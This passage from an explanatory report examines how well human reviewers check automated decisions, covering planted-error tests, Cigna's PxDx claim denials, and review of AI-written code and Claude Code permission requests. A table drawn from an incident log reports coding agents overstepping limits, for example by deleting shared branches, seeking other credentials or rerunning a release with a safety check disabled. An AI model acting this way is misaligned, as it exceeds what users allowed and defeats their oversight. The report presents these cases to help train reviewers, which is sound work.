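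The planted errors should include payments that are too low as well as too high, and claims that the system should have flagged but didn't. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. Every system missed seven of them, all of which he had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may have different weaknesses, but the Berlin experiments also give reason to test for each kind of failure separately. American airports replace images that nearly every screener finds and reconsider those that screeners often miss, in case they are unrealistically difficult. The office could do the same with its planted errors, and retire any that a new version of the system no longer makes.

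Where the office plants the errors also matters. Suppose software checks all proposals and passes only suspicious ones to the reviewer. The office plants 100 errors among all the proposals, the software passes on 70 of them, and the reviewer catches 63. She has caught 90% of the errors she saw, but 37 of the 100 got through. If the office had planted errors only among the cases she sees, it would not have learned how many the software misses. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting flaws across all of the agents' activity.

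### How many planted items are enough

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her measured detection rate is 80%. But she may have been lucky or unlucky with those 20, and the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

Planted errors accumulate slowly. If one case in 50 contains a planted error and a reviewer checks 100 cases a day, she sees two a day. She will have seen 20 after 10 working days and 100 after 50 working days.

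An office that judges her too early will make mistakes. Suppose it sends reviewers for retraining if they catch less than 70% of planted errors:

| Reviewer's true detection rate | Chance of retraining after 20 planted errors | Chance of retraining after 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | Less than 1% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

With 20 planted errors in a test, one in four of the weaker reviewers passes. The stronger reviewer will probably pass any single test, but if the office repeats it after every 20 planted errors, she will take it about 22 times in a year of 220 working days and have about an 86% chance of failing at least once.

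Planting errors more often would change what the office is measuring. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, planting an error in one case in 50 roughly doubles the share of wrong outputs the reviewer sees. Planting one in ten makes it about six times as high. She would finish 100 planted errors in ten days, but her result would probably be too good, because people find more of what they are looking for when it is common. It is better to wait, or to combine several reviewers' results when the question is about the whole team. At one planted error in 50 cases, ten reviewers will together see 100 in five days.

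The confidence interval is also valid only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong currencies but only 40% of missing dependants. If the office plants 16 errors of the first kind and 4 of the second, she will catch about 16 of the 20, or 80%. If real errors are evenly split between the two kinds, she will catch only 65% of them, and planting more errors in the same proportions won't reveal this. The office should report the results for each kind separately.

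### Override rates and second readings

Many organisations already record how often reviewers overrule an AI system, and ICO recommends keeping a log of these decisions with the reasons. The override rate costs almost nothing to calculate, but a low one can mean opposite things:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Careless reviewer, poor system | Careful reviewer, excellent system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 5 |
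| Wrong outputs she rejects | 5 | 4 |
| Correct outputs she rejects | 1 | 2 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Wrong results at the end | 46 | 3 |

Planted errors would quickly tell the two apart. Out of 20, the careless reviewer would catch about 2 and the careful one about 16.

The log is more useful for measuring false rejections. Over 50 days, a reviewer sees 5,000 real outputs. If 2% of them are wrong and she catches 60% of the errors but also rejects 1% of correct outputs, she rejects about 109 outputs. A colleague can recheck all of these and find that about 49 were rejected by mistake. That puts her false rejection rate at 1%, with an interval of about 0.8% to 1.3%, without any planted items. Her 40 missed errors are much harder to find because they are scattered among almost 4,900 approvals.

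An independent second reading can find some of the errors that a reviewer misses. A second person decides the same case without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and preferably without seeing the AI's output. A third person settles any disagreement. This tests reviewers on the system's real errors, so nobody has to create realistic ones. It also corrects some of those errors before they do harm, which planted items can't do.

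But second readings take a lot of time when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the second reader has to read 5,000 cases to cover 100 real errors, which takes about 333 hours at four minutes per case. At the same pace, a reviewer can get through 100 planted errors in under seven hours, plus the time to prepare them.

Second readers miss errors too, and often the same ones. Suppose neither person would ever recognise 20 of the 100 errors. Of the other 80, the first reviewer catches 60 and the second catches 64, with 48 in common. The office would see that the first reviewer caught 48 of the 64 errors the second reader found, or 75%, when her true detection rate is 60%. Two reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors if both have adopted the same system's mistakes.

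The best arrangement is probably to plant errors throughout the year and have a second person read a small random sample of cases. The sample would also show which kinds of error the system currently makes, which would help in choosing the errors to plant.

### Objections to planted items

Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, as airport screeners sometimes do, and start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of an error. More realistic planted items reduce this problem. Some TIP systems use complete images of bags that staff have put together and checked in advance, but these work only where the screener can't see the real bag. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people probably catch more flaws when they suspect a test, so a high score may overstate a reviewer's ability. A low score is still informative, because a reviewer who misses half of the errors in a slightly artificial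 test is unlikely to do better with real ones.

Some reviewers will resent being tricked by their employer, or having to work on claims that don't exist. The office should tell them about the programme before it starts, though not which cases are planted, and count planted cases as part of their normal workload. Reviewers also benefit from the programme, because they find out what they miss and can use the results to support a complaint about working conditions. If the whole team catches fewer errors on its busiest days, that is good evidence that it has too many cases.

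American screeners complained that parts of their annual certification made them anxious, which hurt their performance, so the authorities spread the exam over the year and allowed practice runs for some parts. Pass rates then rose, but the practice runs might have raised them without making anyone better at screening.

The most serious worry is that managers will use the results to punish people, which would push reviewers to reject anything doubtful. The office should also look at false rejections, and it should retrain reviewers who do poorly. American airports mostly work this way. A low TIP score leads to training, and a screener's job depends on separate certification tests. But the office can't promise that the results will never have consequences. If a reviewer has been retrained twice and still catches only 30 of 100 planted errors, the office should give her other work, because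 claimants are relying on a check that she isn't providing.

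## Cigna's claim denials and the time given to each case

Planted errors can show how well a reviewer checks the cases she reads, but her working day limits how many she can read. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, signed denials so fast that they could hardly have read the claims. The article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, relied on internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna disputes the account, and a lawsuit about it is still under way.

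### Matching codes and signing batches

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company listed tests and treatments, and the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. When a bill arrives, software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes. Cigna pays automatically if they match, and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims.

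Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

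At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 claims. In that time, they could have given three minutes each to at most 2,000 claims, fewer than one in 100, and only by spending no time on the rest. Giving every claim three minutes would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 63 people reviewing for six hours a day over 40 working days.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain, received one of the denials. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

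In one document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would be 15,000 out of 300,000. So few appeals are a poor check on the doctors' work. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Cigna that PxDx might be leaving people to pay for care their insurance should cover. According to ProPublica, she based her argument on a reversal rate of about 80% for denials of prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need in advance.

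That comparison is weak, because PxDx deals with cheaper procedures after the patient has had them, and people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. But many of the denials that nobody appeals could still be wrong. If a fifth of the other 285,000 were wrong, an office that counted only successful appeals would miss 57,000 mistakes.

### Cigna's account

Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. In an undated statement on its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all the claims it receives. It says the review happens after patients have been treated, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. According to Cigna, doctors can resubmit a claim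 with a corrected diagnosis code, and those in its network shouldn't bill the patient if Cigna doesn't pay. Cigna also denies that its medical directors have any incentive to reject claims, and says the savings go to its clients, such as employers.

These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If Cigna denied 6% of the claims it checked, 300,000 denials would mean it checked about five million. The high share of automatic payments benefits doctors and patients, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the rest.

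Cigna also says that PxDx involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether services are medically necessary. A fixed set of matching rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a much simpler one than a language model. The difference matters little to the doctor who has to sign the denials, because she still has to decide whether a machine's proposal is right for the patient.

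In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides summarise their case, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't give another figure. They say that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. Cigna argues that these doctors could work efficiently because its policies already reflected the medical evidence.

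A doctor can quickly compare two codes with a policy, but she adds little by doing so because the software has already done it. PxDx is most likely to go wrong when the codes leave out something important about the patient. To find the omission, she would need the patient's file and the time to read it.

### The lawsuit

Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of their claims and let others continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

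One of Cigna's medical officers swore that PxDx had not been used on the claims of three of the six patients. The patients produced no evidence against this, so those three could no longer challenge the system. The judge also dismissed the demand for unpaid benefits, because none of the six had identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to the money.

The dispute over human review went forward. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx to make the decisions. Drozd rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

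At that stage, a judge must assume that the patients' factual allegations are true. Drozd therefore decided what would follow if the 1.2-second figure were right. Nobody has yet proved that figure at trial.

By August 2026, two of the original six patients remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

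### Laws on review by a clinician

Part of the lawsuit is based on a California law that already required a clinician to make these decisions. California has since added rules on software in Senate Bill 1120, and Arizona has passed its own law, House Bill 2175.

| Law | Operative words | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| California Health and Safety Code, section 1367.01(e) | "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" | Only a licensed physician or other health professional with this competence may deny a request as medically unnecessary |
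| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | "independent medical judgment" | The insurer's medical director must review each such denial individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

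These laws set a standard of judgement for reviews but no minimum time. The EU's AI Act also sets a standard of judgement, by requiring reviewers to have competence and authority.

SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system only matches codes. The law doesn't state a minimum review time, but it implies one by listing what the clinician has to consider, since a doctor has to at least open a patient's history to consider it. Arizona's wording is broader because it would also rule out just accepting a nurse's recommendation.

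Both laws leave gaps. Many American employers pay their staff's medical claims out of their own funds and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law generally prevents states from applying their insurance laws to such plans.

A legal minimum, such as three minutes per denial, would be easier to enforce than a standard of judgement, because an inspector could check it in the computer's log. But it would waste time on obvious cases, and a reviewer could satisfy it by leaving a file open without reading it. Reviewers might also come to spend only the minimum on cases that need 20 minutes.

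A low threshold would probably work better as a trigger for inspection. If a reviewer decides most of her cases in under 15 seconds, a regulator could ask to see how she does it. Drozd similarly used time as evidence that the doctors could not have exercised judgement.

### A time budget for 500 decisions

A manager can work out how many reviewers she needs by multiplying the number of decisions a day by the minutes each check takes, then dividing by the minutes each reviewer has available a day. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier examples receives 500 proposed payments a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Each reviewer has 360 minutes a day for checking, with the rest of an eight-hour day left for breaks, training and meetings.

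500 × 3 ÷ 360 = 4.2

The office therefore needs five reviewers. Together they have 300 minutes a day to spare, which they can use for second readings or difficult cases. But if one is ill, the other four can check only 480 cases.

Suppose the office has two reviewers. Together they have 720 minutes, enough to check 240 cases properly. The manager can hire three more people, have the two reviewers check only the riskiest 240 cases, or have them check all 500 and spend about 86 seconds on each.

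We can compare these options using the error rates from the earlier briefing. Of the 500 proposals, 50 involve foreign income, and 11 of those are wrong. 9 of the 450 ordinary ones are also wrong. We assume that a reviewer with three minutes per case catches 80% of the errors in the cases she checks.

| Option | Cases checked | Time per case | Errors caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers | 500 | 3 minutes | 16 |
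| Two reviewers, 240 cases chosen by risk | All 50 with foreign income and 190 others | 3 minutes | About 12 |
| Two reviewers, 240 cases chosen at random | 240 | 3 minutes | About 8 |
| Two reviewers, less time per case | 500 | 86 seconds | 12 if they catch 59%, 8 if they catch 40% |

Hiring catches the most errors. If the office can't hire, choosing cases by risk is better than cutting the time for each case, unless reviewers can still catch at least 59% of the errors in less than half the time. They might if most errors are easy to see, as a payment in the wrong currency may be. Hurried reviewers may also overturn more correct payments, and the table doesn't count those.

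Another disadvantage of cutting the time per case is that the records don't show it. An office that gives each of its 500 cases 86 seconds can report that a person reviewed them all, while an office that checks only 240 has to admit that the other 260 went out unchecked.

An insurer can't choose cases by risk in the same way, because California and Arizona require a clinician to decide each denial for medical necessity. If it has too few doctors, it can't let the software deny the other 260 claims, but it can pay them without review. Cigna used to do this with a test for nerve damage. According to ProPublica, the company estimated in 2014 that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

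At that rate, paying 260 claims without review would cost about $35,000 a day if every denial would have been right. Three more doctors at $150 an hour, an invented but plausible wage, would cost $3,600 a day, so a three-minute review would be far cheaper than paying the claims. But former executives told ProPublica that a traditional denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor examine the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. At $200 each, reviewing the 260 claims would cost $52,000, more than paying them.

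Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed PxDx, objected that manual review would require hiring many more medical directors and raise the cost of medicine. That is a fair reason to want to avoid manual review, but an insurer can also avoid it by paying the claim. If a claim is worth too little to justify three minutes of a doctor's time, the insurer can hardly say it refused the claim on the basis of a doctor's judgement.

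Three minutes per case is an average. If 400 cases take one minute each and 100 take 11 minutes each, the total is still 1,500 minutes. A manager who expected every case to take three minutes would leave reviewers too little time for the cases that need the most thought. She should let them use the time they save on easy cases for hard ones, and judge them on the whole day's work.

### Experiments on time and wrong advice

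The comparison depends on how many errors people miss when they have less time. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* by asking participants to predict how students would do in a course, with an AI's prediction in front of them. They studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and found that people were less inclined to stick with the AI's answer when they had more time to decide.

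In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time for predictions the AI was less confident about. Combined with an explanation, this improved decisions where the AI was both unsure and wrong. The approach follows the same idea as choosing cases by risk and has the same weakness, because reviewers get the least time to catch an error when the AI is confident but wrong.

The participants had only seconds for each decision, and the students' details fitted on one screen. The experiments support giving rushed people more time, but can't show whether a doctor with a 30-page file needs three minutes or ten.

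Later results with specialists are less clear. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images of tissue. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they replaced a correct initial estimate with a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more serious.

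The same group published a second analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), about cases in which the AI's wrong advice resembled the expert's own wrong estimate. Experts tended to accept such advice, but time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency. With only 28 participants, both results are uncertain. The experts had also made their own estimates before they saw the advice, which may have reduced the harm from haste.

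The experiments are more consistent with a minimum review time that depends on the task than with a simple rule that each extra minute makes a reviewer less reliant on the AI. A reviewer with less than the minimum can't take in the evidence, and 1.2 seconds is clearly too short for a patient's file. The benefit of time beyond the minimum depends on how the reviewer uses it.

### Why reviewers may not use the time they have

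Reviewers may look at a case less because they have the AI, as the breast screening readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment did. They may also use their time to confirm what they already believe, as the people who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues did. Others look without taking in what they see, as some of the Berlin students did. A longer time limit alone would probably have changed little for any of these people.

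Employers can also discourage reviewers from using the time they have for each case. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a patient's file would have looked slow beside a colleague who signed 50 denials in ten seconds. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. That may be true of their pay, but a scorecard like this still rewards speed.

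Giving reviewers a target for agreeing with the system is worse than giving them too little time, because a reviewer could spend all afternoon on a file and still have almost no freedom to act on what she found. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes a different system from Cigna's, nH Predict, which estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. In internal documents from 2023, naviHealth, the company that built it, set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

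Giving reviewers more time also doesn't correct a mistaken rule unless they are willing and allowed to question it, as Van Terheyden's first appeal shows. The Cigna doctor who handled it cited Van Terheyden's medical records, so the decision involved more than matching codes. But the doctor treated the lack of an earlier diagnosis as a reason to refuse the test that would provide one.

The benefits office can use planted errors to test whether more time helps its reviewers. It could allow 86 seconds per case in some weeks and three minutes in others, then compare the share of planted errors they catch. It would need about 80 planted errors at each setting to have a good chance of distinguishing a 60% detection rate from an 80% one. If reviewers do no better with three minutes, the manager should check how they use the extra time before she takes it away.

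## Engineers who review AI-written code and agents' requests

Software companies face a shortage of reviewing time much like Cigna's, because AI tools write code faster than engineers can read it. On most teams, an engineer must submit each proposed change (a pull request) to a colleague, who reads it, comments and either approves it or asks for corrections. Once the change is approved, the team merges it into the product. If it causes trouble later, someone can revert it by submitting another change that undoes it.

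An engineer who works with an AI agent also reviews what the agent is about to do. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, was designed to ask for permission before running a command or editing a file. Each request takes seconds to read, but an engineer may get hundreds a day. A mistaken approval can be harder to undo than a bad change to the code, since a command that deletes a database may run as soon as the engineer approves it.

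### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61. After allowing for trends that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

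The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Software took over much of the work:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

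These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 changes the company used to produce, it now produced about 310. Engineers commented on about 65 of these, up from 39, and approved about 146 without comment, up from 50. They reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if she had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the extra changes without it. An approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, though, since a short, correct change may not need a comment.

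People still scrutinized AI-written code. Compared with similar changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The wait for a careful review also grew. Before the surge, nine in ten changes that received human comments were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish nine in ten peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered mainly because more changes skipped careful human review.

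### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all changes. The share of changes that the team merged stayed fairly flat, falling from 91% to 85%.

The merge rate is weak evidence because the approval process itself had changed. If software approves changes that a person would have questioned, the merge rate stays high whatever the quality. Reverts are more informative, but somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it. Here is an invented example:

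| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 186 (6%) |
| Faulty changes noticed and reverted | 20 (half) | 62 (a third) |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes still in the product | 20 | 124 |

The revert rate has the same weakness as the override rate, because it combines how often the work is wrong with how often people notice. Growth in the number of changes can also lower it. If a company always reverts 2% of its changes two months after merging them, and merges 10% more changes each month, the reverts in any month equal only about 1.7% of that month's changes.

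Teams also repair many faults without reverting anything. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. They had no records showing whether these fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

They looked for a sign of the second. Within a week of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code than after other changes. She was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that she was busier in general rather than repairing the earlier change. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses faults that a colleague fixed or that were found months later.

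He and colleagues therefore conclude only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out other harms. The company could learn more by having engineers closely read a random sample of merged changes from before and after the mandate, without telling them which period each came from. It could also test reviewers with planted faults, as airports do with screeners.

### When users approve 97% of requests

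Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An approval rate, like an override rate, can't show whether users trust the agent for good reason or have stopped reading its requests, because a careful engineer and an inattentive one can have the same rate. If 10 of 1,000 requests would do damage, an engineer who rejected only those 10 would approve 99% and look even more careless than the average user.

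Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they are willing to disagree with the agent when they have something substantial to read. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. An engineer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, while few people care much about how an agent does a routine task like listing the files in a folder.

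Anthropic got better evidence by planting a dangerous request in a coding study. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated check that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, on the commands.

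| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the share caught to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, though testers who got through that many requests may have been hastier from the start. Sending people fewer requests would not be enough to make them good at catching dangerous commands, because testers missed about five out of six even early in a session.

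Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. An engineer would probably be more careful with her company's database. But even if she caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, she would still miss more than half of them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users may choose manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model did the grading.

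### New and experienced users

Many users stop approving actions one by one. A February 2026 Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. By 750 sessions, the share is above 40%, Blockchain News reports. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

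Experienced users approve more actions automatically and also interrupt more often. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each output to watching the system while it runs.

The higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that experienced users supervise the agent more closely overall. It also doesn't show how well they supervise it, because nobody counted the harmful actions they failed to interrupt. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

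The 97% figure covers only the requests that people still see, so it also depends on users' settings. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands.

### Who answers for AI-written code

An approval doesn't prove that anyone read the code, so some projects have rules about who is responsible for it. For example, *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), makes the person who submits a change fully responsible for it. The submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing rules, and add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. An AI agent may not add that line.

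The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, may reject the work without reviewing it in detail. Maintainers can also ask for a fuller explanation or more testing, or give the change lower priority for review.

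This is process accountability under fairly good conditions, because contributors know in advance that they may have to explain themselves and the person asking knows enough to recognise a poor explanation. The rule also makes the person who saved time by using AI do the first check, which is fair when maintainers are short of time. Under the kernel's rules, AI assistants should also try to reproduce any non-trivial bug they find before reporting it, because many unverified reports turn out to be wrong and take up maintainers' time.

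The weakness is that maintainers can't see whether a contributor read her code, and she can ask an AI system to write the explanation. Someone who submits one change and disappears has little to lose, unlike a long-standing contributor with a reputation to protect.

In its rules, the kernel project also asked contributors to disclose AI use by adding an "Assisted-by" tag that named the tool and model. In July 2026, the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag, arguing that not everyone used it, that it gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody was sure what the information was for. Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied on the mailing list that the project's other guidelines still clearly included a request for contributors to disclose such tools. Other developers on the list said they used the information to decide how to review a change and how urgently.

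By September, the Linux kernel documentation asked only for a general label without the model's name. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reported that the project decided in October to drop the tag altogether. The rule on responsibility remains. Losing the model's name matters most to reviewers who know where particular models tend to fail, because they can no longer use that knowledge to choose what to check. But they could never fully rely on the tag, since contributors could leave it out.

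A company could instead require a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. This would add subject knowledge, which seems to be the best protection against automation bias, but give all the reviewing to the people with the least time. A senior engineer who signs off for six juniors, each submitting 44 changes a month (about the average in He and colleagues' study), would have 264 changes to read, or about 13 per working day. At 20 minutes each, that would take more than four hours a day.

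If her employer doesn't give her those hours, she will approve many changes without reading them properly. The juniors may also check their own work less carefully because they expect her to catch mistakes. When something goes wrong, her name is on the change, so she is in much the same position as the operators in Elish's "moral crumple zones". The kernel's rule works better as the number of contributors grows because each new contributor also adds reviewing time, although the maintainers still have to read what she sends.

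### Material for training reviewers

A reviewer responsible for AI-written code also needs to know what to look for. GitHub's *The executive's guide* advises keeping changes small enough to review properly. It calls automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and leaves people to judge whether the logic is right and fits the rest of the code. These principles are sensible for any code, but a reviewer also needs to know which mistakes a particular AI system makes.

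Anthropic's examples of what its agents have done wrong are closer to a capability briefing. They come from an internal incident log, and Anthropic used them to explain what auto mode should block. An employer could also use them to train people, with the suggested questions in the last column.

| Situation | What the agent did | What the reviewer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code) | Tried to delete branches from the shared server | Did I mean the shared copies too? |
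| The user asked it to cancel "my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | Is this job mine? |
| It lacked permission for part of a task | Searched for other login credentials | Did I allow it to use these? |
| A safety check stopped the release of new software | Tried again with the check turned off | Why did the check fail? |
| It wanted to share a script to find a fault | Tried to put the script on an outside website | Is anything in it confidential? |

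Each of these actions could look like a reasonable next step to someone approving requests quickly. The Berlin experiments suggest that engineers should practise with such requests, mixed in with harmless ones, instead of only reading about them. How often each failure happens isn't clear from the examples, so an employer would have to measure that before writing a full briefing.

### Leaving routine review to software

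In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on). The software engineer Addy Osmani makes a similar case for code review. He claims that well-configured AI reviewers catch 70–80% of the easy problems, which leaves people free to think about how the software fits together and whether it does what the business needs. That figure is best treated as a practitioner's estimate.

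The main argument is that people can't read everything. Saoud Khalifah, whose company sells AI verification, says in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* that reviewing the thousands of lines an agent writes could take weeks and cancel out the time it saved. Google Cloud describes the people who review, test and integrate code as the new bottleneck. Auto mode may make this worse by giving them more to review. Anthropic says that business customers who use it ship about 25% more pull requests.

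The case is strong for permission requests, where software caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It is weaker for code, because a faulty calculation may look normal, while a command to delete a database is obviously dangerous. He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated code reviewers.

Users also know what they meant to allow, which the software has to infer. In an earlier test, auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a change may not want it to overwrite the shared record of everyone's work. A short question that describes the consequence in plain words would probably make better use of the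 user's knowledge than a stream of technical commands.

The main objection is that reviewers who see only the important changes will lose practice and context. An engineer who regularly reads her colleagues' ordinary work learns how the parts of the product depend on each other. When she reviews a major change to the payment system, she may remember that the refund system uses the same code. Someone who reads one change in fifty has to work out that connection during the review and may miss it.

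He and colleagues cite research on this problem, including work on "cognitive debt", which builds up when a team understands less and less of its own code. They suggest that such problems could accumulate unnoticed as people examine less code, but their data don't measure this. It is also uncertain how quickly people lose skills they stop using, as the dispute about Polish endoscopists shows. The old arrangement may also have given engineers less practice than it seems to, because an engineer learns little from a change she approves without reading.

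Someone also has to decide which changes are routine. The software that sorts the changes may classify a one-line edit that switches a currency as trivial, and then nobody reads it. The people who review the important changes would never learn that the software had misclassified it.

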